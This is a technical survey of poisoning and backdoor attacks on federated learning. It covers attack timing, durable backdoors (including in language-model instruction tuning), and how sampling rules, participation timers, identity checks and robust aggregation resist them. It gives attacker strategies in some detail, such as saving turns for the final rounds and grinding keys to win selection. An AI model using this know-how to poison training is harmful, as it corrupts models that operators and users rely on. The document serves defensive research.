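Language models also pick up backdoors quickly. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied instruction tuning, which trains a language model to answer requests, using two seven-billion-parameter models, ten clients and 100 rounds. All the clients were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread across the clients, the backdoors worked on more than 92% of triggered inputs.

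To follow the process, Zhao and colleagues estimated a backdoor direction $v$ in each round from the difference between the average updates of affected and unaffected clients. They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into the part along that direction, $\Delta_v$, and the rest, and calculated

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert\Delta_v\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta-\Delta_v\rVert^2}.$$

This "backdoor signal-to-noise ratio" rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. The more clients had poisoned data, the earlier it peaked.

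At first the model does not give the attacker's chosen answer to triggered inputs, so the poisoned examples produce large changes. Once the model has learned the backdoor, those examples change little and the signal shrinks, so the decline does not mean that the backdoor faded. A backdoor introduced late would also be new to the model and might produce a similar peak, but Zhao and colleagues did not test a late start. Their results show that an attacker can plant a backdoor quickly, but not which part of training is best for doing so.

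### Backdoors that outlast the attack

Attackers can also design backdoors to resist later training. *FedSurrogate* (2026) explains that an early method, Neurotoxin (2022), restricts malicious updates to parameters that honest clients rarely change. The attacker hides the backdoor in the parameters with the smallest recent gradients, so later honest updates mostly leave it intact. This increases what Seddik and colleagues call $\pi$, the number of honest steps that a backdoor survives.

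Newer methods last longer. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested one, EDBA, on CIFAR-10 with clients whose data differed. Malicious clients took part only in the first 400 rounds, and the server used FLAME, a defence that removes outlying updates and adds noise to the model. EDBA's success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the rates for Neurotoxin and a simple patch trigger gradually fell.

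This is the clearest exception to the finding that early poison disappears, though 400 rounds may not count as early. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Hao and colleagues, the model converged in about 200 rounds, so EDBA may have had many rounds to plant a backdoor in an almost finished model.

*SPA* (2025) tested a shorter attack much later in training. Three malicious clients, which the server selected at random, poisoned the model between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Without any defence, the backdoor kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. The method trains the model to represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class, so training by honest clients is less likely to disturb the backdoor. The late start probably helped too, because honest updates are usually small after 2,000 rounds.

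Even one malicious client may be enough for an attack to succeed. *DOPA* (2025) reports success rates near 100% throughout 2,000 rounds against several defences. Against a trimmed mean, the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds.

How long a backdoor appears to last also depends on the success rate below which researchers consider it gone. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studied backdoors in surveillance systems, success rates above 40% fell quickly after the attack ended, but lower ones persisted for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, the rate did not settle below 20% within 919 rounds. Such a backdoor would seem short-lived with a threshold of 40% but durable with one of 20%. A 20% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

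*STAIN-FL* also found that, with plain averaging, continuous attacks reached an average peak success rate of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for sparse attacks. But the most persistent backdoor came from a sparse attack, which reduced ordinary accuracy by only 1.7 points on average.

### Why the best time differs

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare how long the model could recover after each attack and what the researchers measured.

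| Study | Aim | Honest training after the attack | Measure | Most favourable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapakshi and colleagues | untargeted | a few rounds after the middle attack, none after the late one | final accuracy | usually the end |
| Yan and colleagues | untargeted | none, attack continues at lower strength | loss of accuracy | critical periods, mostly early |
| Hao and colleagues | backdoor | none | attack success rate | from round 100 of 500 to the end |
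| Zhao and colleagues | backdoor | none | strength of the signal in each round | early, but no late start tested |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | backdoor | more than 1,000 rounds | success rate after the attack | only the first 400 rounds tested |

Three of the five studies continue the attack until training ends, so they cannot show whether the effects of early poisoning last. An attacker with unlimited access to the cohort can start early and continue, so it does not have to choose between early and late rounds. The choice matters to an attacker who can poison only a limited number of updates, perhaps because the server caps participation or each poisoned update risks detection.

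The best timing for that attacker depends mostly on the aim. Flipping the labels of a common class does most harm at the end of training, because honest clients have the correct labels and will repair earlier damage. An attacker planting a backdoor has more choice of when to act, because honest clients have no examples that contradict it. The attacker can start after the largest honest updates have passed, as long as enough rounds remain to plant the backdoor. If planting takes only a few rounds, the attacker can wait until shortly before release. An attacker with a durable backdoor can finish hundreds of rounds earlier, perhaps at an hour when few honest phones are online and the attacker's clients fill most of the cohort.

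The best time for an untargeted attack is less certain, perhaps because it depends on the attack's strength. Mild label flipping at the start of training did no lasting harm in the 2020 experiment, but an MPAF attack in the middle of training left three networks with accuracy close to random guessing. If an attack is strong enough that the network cannot recover in the remaining rounds, the attacker loses little by attacking early.

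The learning rate could change when any of these attacks does most harm. If the rate starts high and falls later, early updates move the model more, but so do the honest updates that follow. Near the end, an attacker who runs the normal software needs more rounds to do the same damage, though the damage then lasts longer. An attacker who scales up their updates can avoid the delay, but those updates are more likely to stand out from the small honest ones around them.

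## Sampling rules that limit how often one client takes part

An attacker who wants to poison the last rounds of training must be selected for them, so a server can limit the damage by controlling how often and when each client takes part. The server can apply such rules without inspecting any updates, so they can work alongside secure aggregation. However, rules that give clients equal numbers of turns over a whole training run can still let attackers fill the last rounds by saving their turns until then.

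### Inviting clients from the whole register

The server can draw each cohort at random from all registered clients, including those that are offline. In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, if the server invites 100 this way, ten malicious clients and only 22 or 23 honest ones respond. The attacker's remaining advantage depends on what the server does with the 67 or 68 unfilled places.

If the server refills the places of missing clients from the clients that are online, the attacker gets 31% of the refilled places too. Averaging only the updates that arrive has the same effect. If the server instead leaves the places empty and counts each missing update as no change, each malicious update keeps its normal weight of one hundredth. Su and colleagues analyse averaging of this kind, in which a client's weight does not depend on who else responds. Their formula also lets the server multiply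 the total to compensate for missing clients, but that would magnify the malicious updates as well.

Empty places also weaken honest training, which matters if the attack lasts more than one round. The table applies the single-parameter model from the previous section. Each client closes 20% of the gap per round, and $D$ is again the distance between the values that honest and malicious data favour.

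| What the server does about absent clients | Damage after one round | After ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refills or ignores their places | 6% of $D$ | 28% | 31% |
| Leaves their places empty | 2% | 15% | 31% |
| Waits for them | 2% | 9% | 10% |

Leaving places empty slows the attack, which helps against a short attack at the end of training but not against a long one, because the attacker still supplies 31% of the updates that arrive. Waiting is the only option that removes the attacker's advantage completely.

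Waiting is rarely practical for phones. If each round took a day so that every invited phone had a night to charge, 3,000 rounds would take more than eight years. Leaving places empty avoids the delay, but the model then learns from only a third as many updates per round. Su and colleagues' proof of convergence also requires less than 64% of the sampled data to be missing, even in the most favourable case, but about 68% is missing in the example.

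McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain that Google did not rely on uniform sampling because phones decide when to connect, so drawing a precisely uniform sample from a large population would be complex and hard to verify. They also considered a method in which phones check in at random, but it needs many available phones. If only 1,000 are available and a round needs 1,000, the server must either pause or take them all, including every phone that an attacker keeps online.

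Inviting from the whole register gives every identity the same chance, so an attacker can adapt by registering more of them.

### Quotas and minimum gaps

A total quota limits how many rounds a client may join during training, while a minimum gap limits how soon it may return. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) defines the gap with a parameter $b$, so a client that last took part in round $\tau$ cannot take part again until round $\tau + b$. The definition also includes a quota of $k$ rounds, so a server can use both limits together.

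The 2020 experiment had 50 clients and 200 rounds with five places each, so an equal quota would give each client 20 of the 1,000 places and the five malicious clients 100 in all. If the malicious clients stay offline for the first 180 rounds, the 45 honest clients fill all 900 places and use up their quotas. The server then has only malicious clients to choose from for the last 20 rounds, and they fill all 100 places.

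A looser quota avoids this outcome but restricts the attacker less. With a quota of 40, honest clients still have about half their turns left after round 180. If honest clients are online a quarter of the time and the attacker's clients are always online, the attacker fills about 31 of the last 100 places, the same as with no quota.

A minimum gap between a client's turns works better here. If each client may take part only once in ten rounds, the five malicious clients can each join at most two of the last 20 rounds. Together they can fill at most ten of the 100 places, which matches their share of the population. More generally, if each client may take part only once in $b$ rounds, $m$ malicious clients can fill at most about $m/b$ places per round over a long period.

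The attacker's clients can still all take part in the same round. A gap of ten rounds is the longest this system can sustain, because it rests 45 clients at a time and leaves only five eligible, just enough to fill a round. The same groups of clients then return in a fixed order, a pattern that *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls cyclic participation. If the attacker's clients hold back for the first nine rounds and all honest clients are available, only the five malicious ones are left for round 10. They then return together every ten rounds, so the last cohort, in round 200, is entirely malicious even though the attacker's clients have had no more turns than any others.

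A shorter gap makes bunching much less likely but allows the attacker more places overall. With a gap of five, 20 clients rest at any time. If all 20 are honest, the five malicious clients compete with 25 others in the last round. They have a 63% chance of getting at least one place, compared with 42% under uniform selection, but only about one chance in 140,000 of getting all five. Over the last 20 rounds, they could fill up to 20 places.

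Gaps also reduce the advantage of staying online. Sun and colleagues prove that participation becomes more even as the gap grows. Consider a simplified version of their model with four clients and one place per round, in which the server is four times as likely to choose the attacker's client as any one honest client when all are eligible. If every client must sit out $R$ rounds after taking part, the attacker's client returns to compete with $3-R$ honest ones. It wins each round with probability $4/(7-R)$, so the average time between its turns is

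$$R + \frac{7-R}{4}.$$

| Rounds a client must sit out | Average rounds between the attacker's turns | Attacker's share of places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.25 | 31% |
| 3 | 4.00 | 25% |

The attacker's advantage disappears when the server enforces the longest possible gap between a client's turns. Any longer, and the server would not have enough eligible clients to fill a cohort. But Sun and colleagues warn that choosing the exact value for cyclic participation is difficult and may slow the system down.

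### Who enforces the gap in Gboard training

Google trains Gboard models with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the finished model hardly depends on any one person's data. It also sets a minimum gap between the rounds in which a phone takes part, because the same amount of noise gives a stronger privacy guarantee if each phone takes part only a few times, at well-separated points.

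According to Google's published accounts, the phones themselves have enforced this limit. During training of the Spanish model that McMahan and Thakurta describe, each phone took part at most once every 24 hours. The training ran for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. McMahan and Thakurta write that a phone can easily keep a record of which models it has contributed to and avoid connecting again.

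In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a timer that makes a phone ineligible for a set period after it takes part in training. They set the timer in multiples of 24 hours because availability follows a daily cycle. The table shows four of the models they trained, all with at least 6,500 phones per round. The longest possible gap between a phone's turns, in rounds, is the estimated number of phones divided by 6,500.

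| Model | Estimated phones | Timer | Shortest gap observed | Longest possible gap | Most rounds for one phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 54 rounds | 127 rounds | 8 of 530 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 526 | 647 | 3 of 1,900 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 48 hours | 371 | 2,000 | 7 of 2,800 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 909 | 2,553 | 3 of 3,600 |

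Few models came close to the longest possible gap between one phone's turns in training, because operators can only estimate how many phones exist and how fast training will run, and a timer set too long would leave the server short of phones. The privacy benefit was still large. For the Spanish model, a longer timer was the main reason measured privacy loss fell from 0.81 to 0.35. Xu and colleagues also trained two models with both a timer and secure aggregation, so the two are compatible in practice.

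*Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) confirms that a timer on the phones still controlled participation in later Gboard training. Google also let other developers set a minimum number of rounds between a client's turns, as described in *Create a federated learning job*, a guide to its Android tools. The system applies this limit whenever a device tries to start training, but the guide does not specify whether the device or the server keeps the record of those turns. Android Developers' *FederatedComputeScheduler.Params* now lists these tools as deprecated, with no direct replacement.

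A timer on the phone offers little protection against an attacker who alters the software. The server would have difficulty catching a phone that returned early, because Gboard phones checked in without identifying themselves, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). Xu and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee holds for "well-behaved clients". That is enough for privacy, because each owner depends on their own phone to follow the limit, but protection against poisoning depends on the attacker's phones following it too.

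A gap that only honest clients observe actually helps the attacker by removing its competitors from the pool. Suppose all 50 clients in the earlier example are always online, and the 45 honest ones rest for nine rounds after each turn while the five malicious ones never rest. If the server fills $x$ places per round with honest clients, about $9x$ of them are resting and $45-9x$ are eligible. The five places are then divided in proportion to the eligible clients:

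$$x = 5\cdot\frac{45-9x}{50-9x}.$$

The solution is about 3.6 honest clients per round. The attacker fills the other 1.4 places, or 28% of the total, compared with 10% if nobody had to wait.

Google's newer system, which trains on data that phones have already uploaded, lets a program on the server decide which uploads to use in each round. Daly and colleagues report that, over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, this raised the shortest gap between a phone's turns from 561 rounds to 1,822 and reduced the most rounds any phone took part in from eight to three. An attacker cannot skip a timer or save up turns for the last rounds. Unless the schedule depends on when uploads arrive, the attacker's expected share of the last rounds equals its share of all uploads. The limit still applies to uploads rather than people, so fake devices would each get their own turns.

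Daly and colleagues also show how unevenly the older system shared places. In 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. With 3,000 rounds of 6,500 places, the average available phone contributed about 0.55 times. A six-day timer would have let a permanently connected phone contribute at most seven times. That is about 13 times the average, so a timer can leave such a phone with a large advantage even when every phone follows it.

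### Correcting for unequal availability

A server can also compensate for unequal availability after it has chosen the cohort. Sun and colleagues describe methods that divide each client's update by its probability of taking part, or by an estimate of that probability. A phone that takes part half as often as another then counts twice as much each time it is included. Their version estimates the probabilities during training and removes the bias for any minimum gap, without the server needing to know clients' availability in advance.

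This gives an attacker a reason to take part rarely. In the example with 50 clients and 200 rounds, an honest client takes part in about 20 rounds, or 10% of them, so the server multiplies its updates by 10. If a malicious client stays away until round 200, its estimated participation is one round in 200, so the server multiplies its update by 200. In a cohort with four honest clients, that update has 20 times the weight of each of theirs and makes up 83% of the total weight.

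The correction works as intended over the whole run, since 20 updates with a weight of 10 count as much as one with a weight of 200. But an attacker can concentrate a whole run's influence in a single round. Sun and colleagues assume that each client's availability stays fixed, which an attacker can easily violate. No published experiment appears to have tested this attack.

The server could cap the extra weight. With a cap of three times an honest client's weight, the malicious client in the example would supply 43% of the total instead of 83%. But the cap would also leave honest clients who are rarely online under-represented.

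FedGS, the method by Wang and colleagues, corrects the selection itself by trying to equalise how often the server chooses each client, while also picking clients whose data differ from one another. At its most extreme setting, it ignores differences in data and always chooses the available clients with the fewest past turns. In the 50-client example, malicious clients that stay offline until round 180 have no turns, while honest ones have an average of 20. The server therefore chooses the malicious clients first until they catch up, which takes the remaining 20 rounds. The attacker fills all 100 places in those rounds, as it does with an equal quota.

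Less extreme settings might separate malicious clients with similar data, but a client's priority grows with every turn it misses, while the bonus for having different data does not. New Sybil clients would also start with no turns, so an attacker could gain priority by registering them near the end of training.

To remedy this, the server could give clients credit only for rounds in which they were online but not chosen. Clients would then gain nothing by staying away, but honest phones that are rarely online would again have less influence than the rest. Alternatively, the server could add a minimum gap. With a gap of ten, the attacker's five clients could fill at most ten of the last 100 places, whatever their priority.

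### Verifiable random selection

When a server chooses clients at random, they normally have to trust that the draw was fair. *Lotto* removes the need for this trust, because a dishonest server could fill cohorts with accomplices to uncover honest clients' data. Each client makes its own draw with a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct.

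At the start of round $r$, the server announces the number of clients $n$ and the number of places $s$. Client $i$ applies the function to $r$ and gets a number $\beta_i$ between 0 and $m$. It volunteers only if

$$\beta_i < \frac{\alpha\,s\,m}{n}.$$

The factor $\alpha$, about 1.3, produces more volunteers than places so that the server is unlikely to run short. The server picks $s$ volunteers at random and sends the list and proofs to everyone on it. The clients check one another's proofs and sign the list, and they abandon the round if anything is wrong. If 1,000 of 200,000 clients are dishonest and each round has 200 places, a dishonest server could, without Lotto, fill more than 5% of every cohort with accomplices. Under Lotto, the chance that accomplices exceed 5% of the cohort in a given round is at most about one in eight million.

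This reference assumes an honest server, which can make the draw itself, so most of Lotto's machinery is unnecessary. Lotto still prevents a malicious client from claiming a place it did not win. But it draws only from clients that already meet conditions such as battery level, so an attacker still gains by staying online. If all 1,000 clients in the earlier example made draws for 100 places, about 130 would win but only 42 of those would be online, and the server would have to abandon the round. Raising $\alpha$ to about 3.1 would produce enough volunteers, but 31 of every 100 of them would be malicious.

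Random draws can also become predictable. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a simple scheme that calculates each cohort from clients' public keys and the round number. Attackers wait until everyone else has registered, then try different keys until they find ones that will be selected. If each key has a 10% chance of selection per round, an attacker would need to try about 1,000 keys to find one that is selected in all of the last three rounds.

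Lotto prevents this search by having a separate authority generate the keys. However, a client's draw depends only on its key and the round number, so an attacker can calculate in advance which rounds its clients will win. The attacker cannot gain extra places this way, but it can find out which of the closing rounds will have the most malicious volunteers. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by taking new random input from a blockchain in each round, so nobody can calculate the draw in advance.

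Lotto's version of scored selection is more useful against dishonest clients. The server excludes the worst-scoring fraction $d$ of clients and draws at random from the rest. In the worst case, every malicious client forges a good enough score to stay in, which raises the attacker's share of the pool from $f$ to

$$\frac{f}{1-d}.$$

An attacker with 5% of the clients can therefore reach at most 20% if the server excludes three-quarters of all clients. If the server took the clients with the highest scores instead, the same attacker might fill the whole cohort. The formula assumes that all clients are equally available. If the attacker already makes up 31% of the clients online, excluding a fifth of the online clients could raise its share to 38%.

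This protection did little to slow training in tests with 700 clients on two image tasks and one language task. The best version excluded clients in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. It reached the target performance as fast as Oort on one task and 1.1 times as fast on the other two, and it was 1.6 to 3 times as fast as random selection. Few slow clients also had poor data, so this version excluded about 36% of clients. An attacker controlling 10% of all clients could therefore have made up about 16% of those left. Only a few clients in the tests were very slow. Excluding a small fraction would help less if most clients were slow or had poor data.

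### Device attestation and identity checks

Every limit on participation depends on recognizing when the same client returns. Without identity checks, an attacker can get around a quota or a required gap between turns by returning under a new name.

Attestation, which Google's 2019 system uses to check that devices and software are genuine, could make a timer on the phone more trustworthy. If the timer is part of the application, an attacker who removes it should fail the check. The record of the phone's last turn also has to be protected from erasure. *DIST-FL* describes rollback attacks on trusted execution environments, in which an attacker restores old stored data and the protected program accepts it as current. The paper deals with servers, but a client could get around its timer in the same way by restoring the record from before its last turn.

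Stronger checks can cover the training itself. Daly and colleagues cite OpenFL, an Intel system designed to let clients train inside protected enclaves. The server verifies which code produced an update before accepting it. This blocks attackers who reverse or multiply their updates, but attackers can still give the genuine code false labels to train on.

Identity checks address Sybil clients more directly. *Lotto* relies on an authority to register each client's key, and it notes that such authorities usually require a unique, verifiable identifier. Hongkong Post, for instance, asks for personal identity documents before it issues an electronic certificate. Such a requirement would make millions of fake clients hard to register, but few people would show identity documents to help train a keyboard's prediction model. Identity checks are more practical among hospitals or banks, which already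 know who their partners are.

An attacker can still buy real phones, even if the checks are perfect. The Spanish model has 6,500 places per round and a gap of 526 rounds. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, holding 1% of the places throughout training would take 65 phones in every round and about 34,000 in total, which would cost $855,000. Holding 1% in only the last 20 rounds would take as few as 1,300 phones, each used once, and cost $32,500. These figures assume that the server selects each phone when the attacker wants it, so the real costs would be higher. A gap therefore makes a long attack much more expensive but does not raise the cost of an attack that uses each phone only once.

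## How large a cohort must be when attackers are over-represented

Even with limits on participation, some malicious clients will reach the cohort, and robust aggregation has to absorb them, but it can absorb only a certain number per round. If a server takes the median of five updates and three malicious clients report +10, the median is +10 whatever the two honest clients report. A trimmed mean that discards one value at each end fails with two malicious clients out of five. If the honest changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the malicious ones are both +10, the server discards 0.1 and one +10, and the other three average 3.5.

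These limits apply to the cohort, but designers often check them against the whole population. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, point out that a system can satisfy its limit overall and still violate it in individual rounds. ("Byzantine" clients are those that may behave arbitrarily badly.) They add that violating the limit removes the guarantee of robustness but does not make damage certain, because the outcome also depends on what the attackers send.

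### Unlucky draws in small cohorts

The smaller the cohort, the more its make-up varies by chance. If the server picks one client per round and 10% of clients are malicious, the chance of 200 honest picks in a row is less than one in a billion.

In the 2020 experiment, five of the 50 clients were malicious, and five clients were selected each round. If the attackers were online as often as honest clients, they would take three or more of the five places in only 0.48% of rounds, but the chance of this happening at least once in 200 rounds is 62%. If the attackers are always online and only 11 honest clients are online with them, they have a majority in 14% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round among the last ten rises from 5% to 78%. Replacing the plain average with a median would therefore give this system little protection just before release.

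### The cohort-size condition

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how large a cohort must be to make such rounds unlikely throughout training. Let $N$ be the number of clients, $\beta$ the fraction that are malicious, and $\alpha$ the fraction of a cohort that the aggregation rule tolerates. Let $T$ be the number of rounds and $\delta$ the accepted risk that malicious clients exceed the tolerance in at least one of them. If the server draws uniformly and $\beta < \alpha < 1/2$, a cohort of $m$ clients is large enough when

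$$m \ge \min\left\{N,\ \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{D(\alpha,\beta)}\right\}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two proportions are:

$$D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

$D$ is zero when the proportions are equal and grows as they separate. A larger $D$ makes it less likely that a sample from a population with a fraction $\beta$ of malicious clients contains a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The probability of this in one round is at most $e^{-mD}$, so the probability over $T$ rounds is at most $Te^{-mD}$. Setting this last bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the condition.

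With 200 rounds, 99% confidence and a tolerance of 40%, $\ln(200/0.01)$ is 9.90. If 10% of clients are malicious, $D$ is 0.311, and the server needs a cohort of about 32 clients. An availability ratio of 4 raises the attacker's effective share to 31%. $D$ then falls to 0.0191, and the server needs about 519 clients.

The table repeats the calculation for an attacker who controls 10% of clients and keeps them online all the time. The last column shows how often a cohort of 32 would contain at least 13 malicious clients, which is more than it can tolerate.

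| Honest availability | Attacker's effective share | Cohort needed | Rounds in which a cohort of 32 exceeds its tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 32 | about 1 in 180,000 |
| 50% | 18% | 77 | 0.26% |
| 25% | 31% | 519 | 15% |
| 20% | 36% | about 2,500 | 34% |
| 15% | 43% | none large enough | 65% |

An operator who chose the cohort size from the attacker's share of the population would therefore expect no failures in 200 rounds, but would see about 31 if honest clients were online a quarter of the time. In the last row, the attacker's effective share is above the tolerance, so a larger cohort makes failure more likely.

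Using the effective share is an approximation because the theorem assumes that the server samples uniformly from a fixed population, whereas the clients online change from round to round. It is reasonable when the pool is large and its make-up is steady. In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, only 325 are online, so the server cannot draw 519. It could avoid sampling risk by taking all 325, of which 31% would be malicious, within its tolerance. The malicious share would exceed that tolerance if fewer than 150 honest clients were online.

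The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Direct calculation gives smaller cohorts, about 25 clients instead of 32 and about 400 instead of 519. The required cohort grows slowly with the number of rounds, $T$, because $T$ appears inside a logarithm. Training for 3,000 rounds instead of 200 raises the two cohorts from 32 to 41 and from 519 to 661. Google's cohorts of 6,500 phones would be more than large enough, but secure aggregation would still prevent the server from taking a median.

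### Diminishing returns from larger cohorts

A server could use a smaller cohort by tolerating more malicious clients. With a tolerance of just under half, the method in the paper gives 144 clients for an effective share of 31%. But Allouah and colleagues show that malicious clients leave an error that more training does not remove, and that for a good aggregation rule this error is proportional to the tolerated fraction. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* that random selection forces a defence to allow for many more malicious clients than the average round contains, and that a server discarding so many updates may permanently exclude honest clients with unusual data.

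A larger cohort lets the server set a lower tolerance, because the malicious fraction stays closer to its average. In the example with 10% malicious clients, a cohort of 32 requires a tolerance of about 40%, a cohort of 341 about 18%, and a cohort of 1,000 about 14.5%. The tolerance falls more slowly as the cohort grows, and it can never drop below the 10% average.

Allouah and colleagues find that, beyond a certain size, a larger cohort improves the error by at most a constant factor. For 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, over 500 rounds and at 99% confidence, they put that size at about 20% of clients. When every client is honest, however, the main error term keeps shrinking as the cohort grows. The limit is less favourable when attackers are over-represented, because the tolerance cannot fall below their effective share.

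To find a minimum cohort size in practice, Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. They tried cohorts of one to 56 clients over 500 rounds, and training failed when the cohort was smaller than about 30. The theorem's minimum is 57, which is cautious here by a factor of almost two. However, the researchers built part of this failure into the simulation by setting every model parameter to zero whenever malicious clients exceeded the tolerance. The test therefore shows how often small cohorts exceed the tolerance, but not how much damage a real attack would then do.

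They also varied how many training steps each client took before reporting, from 5 to 35. More steps made the model more accurate under the stronger attacks. Averaging over many steps reduces the random differences between honest updates, which makes malicious updates harder to disguise.

### Clipping for rounds with a malicious majority

Instead of preventing malicious majorities, a server can limit what they achieve. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, do this by clipping, which scales down long vectors in the same way as norm bounding:

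$$\text{clip}_\lambda(x) = \min\left\{1, \frac{\lambda}{\lVert x\rVert}\right\}x.$$

In their method, the server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, each selected client reports only how its own gradient changed between the last two versions of the model. The server clips these reports, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

The clipping limit $\lambda$ is proportional to the distance the model moved in its last step. Honest gradients should change little when the model has moved little, so clipping leaves honest reports mostly intact. Malicious clients can shift the estimate only by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, even if they fill the entire cohort. As training converges, the steps get shorter, so $\lambda$ shrinks and malicious clients can shift the estimate less.

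Small errors could still accumulate, so the server occasionally draws a much larger cohort and recalculates the gradient from scratch, without clipping. In those rounds, each client must use all of its data. The cohort must also be large enough to keep the share of malicious clients within the tolerance even if all of them are selected. If 10% of clients are malicious and the tolerance is 40%, the cohort must include a quarter of all clients. With 1,000 clients, the server needs 250, which is feasible if 325 are online, but with a million phones it would need 250,000 at once.

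The proof also assumes that the server samples uniformly and knows an upper bound, below half, on the fraction of malicious clients, that honest clients' data do not differ too much, and that gradients change smoothly as the model moves. Allouah and colleagues object that the final error grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of large rounds. If one round in 100 is large, the part of the error caused by differences between clients' data can be about 100 times what it would be if every round were large.

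Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a simple classifier with 15 honest and five malicious clients, and four of the 20 trained in each round. The malicious clients behaved honestly until they had a majority in a round, then sent updates that pushed the model back to its starting point. Under uniform selection, they would have a majority in only about 3% of rounds. Those rounds were enough to keep the model near its starting point when the server did not clip, but training converged to the correct solution when it did.

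A simpler version for neural networks, which has no proof of convergence, clips the difference between each client's update and the server's previous combined update. In a test on handwritten digits with the same numbers of honest and malicious clients, neither of the two robust rules withstood the push-back attack without clipping. Against the other attacks, each rule did at least as well with clipping as without it.

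### Counting absent clients

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, avoid malicious majorities by including clients outside the cohort in each aggregation. Their method, DeMoA, stores each client's latest momentum (a running average of its gradients). In each round, the server applies a robust aggregation rule to the new values from the cohort and the stored values from everyone else. If 10% of all clients are malicious, they supply 10% of the values, even in a round when they fill the whole cohort.

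DeMoA stores a value for each client, which could remove much of the advantage of staying online because each client counts once however often it takes part. But it shrinks the stored values at a rate that assumes all clients take part equally often, so values from honest clients that are rarely online would fade too far, while those from an attacker's always-available clients would stay fresh. Sybil clients would also each get their own stored value.

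The server must recognise every client and see its individual updates, which rules out anonymous phones and ordinary secure aggregation. It would also need about 73 terabytes of storage for a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters and 13 million phones, at four bytes per parameter.

Otsuka and colleagues compared DeMoA with clipping and with two ordinary methods, using 25 clients, five of them malicious. All four methods used robust aggregation. Each client had a 50% chance of taking part in a round in one set of tests and a 10% chance in another. Malicious clients would outnumber honest ones in about one round in 2,200 at the 50% rate and one in 13 at the 10% rate.

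The ordinary methods failed by the fourth pass through the handwritten-digit data at the higher rate, and during the first pass through CIFAR-10 at the lower rate. Clipping kept training stable when clients had similar data, though with lower accuracy than DeMoA, and sometimes failed completely when their data differed. DeMoA was the most accurate method in most settings but performed poorly with some aggregation rules.

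The proof for DeMoA covers far weaker attackers than the experiments do. In a simplified example from Otsuka and colleagues, where a tenth of clients take part in each round, the proof allows fewer than 0.2% of clients to be malicious, whereas the experiments tested 20%. They also leave to later work the study of attacks designed specifically to exploit the stored values.

### Tests at different selection rates

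Maric and Abbas varied participation more finely. They simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and counted the rounds in which malicious clients made up at least a third of the clients present. When each client took part in 2% of rounds, an average of four were present, and malicious clients reached that share in more than 21% of non-empty rounds.

They then trained a model by taking the median of client updates while malicious clients reversed theirs. With 60 clients present on average, the squared error in the parameters fell below 0.001. With six, it stayed around 0.01 and fluctuated. Skipping every round with fewer than eight clients removed the fluctuations but slowed training. Saving updates until at least eight had arrived was nearly as fast as using no minimum and kept the error low.

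Both remedies address chance variation among equally available clients. Maric and Abbas give the effective-share formula for attackers who take part more often, but their simulations use the same rate for all clients. If their malicious clients were available four times as often as honest ones, they would make up 41% of participants on average. This is above the one-third threshold, so waiting for more clients would not help.

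Defences that try to identify malicious clients can also depend on the make-up of the cohort. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents *SafeFL*, which starts by grouping similar updates and treating the largest group as honest. If coordinated attackers were the majority in a round, SafeFL could keep the poisoned updates and discard the honest ones. The standard tests are unlikely to trigger this failure, because all clients take part in every round and 30% are malicious.

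In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier defences for often relying on fixed ways of selecting clients. They show that defences can also be sensitive to other settings. With 20% of clients malicious, none of the seven existing defences they tested consistently stopped a backdoor across ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and length of local training.

A server with its own trusted data may not need most clients to be honest. FedVal scores each update on the server's examples and gives better-performing updates more weight. Valadi and colleagues report that it remained robust when 80% of participating clients were malicious, and that ten examples per class could be enough. The server must be able to inspect individual updates, and ordinary examples would not expose a backdoor.

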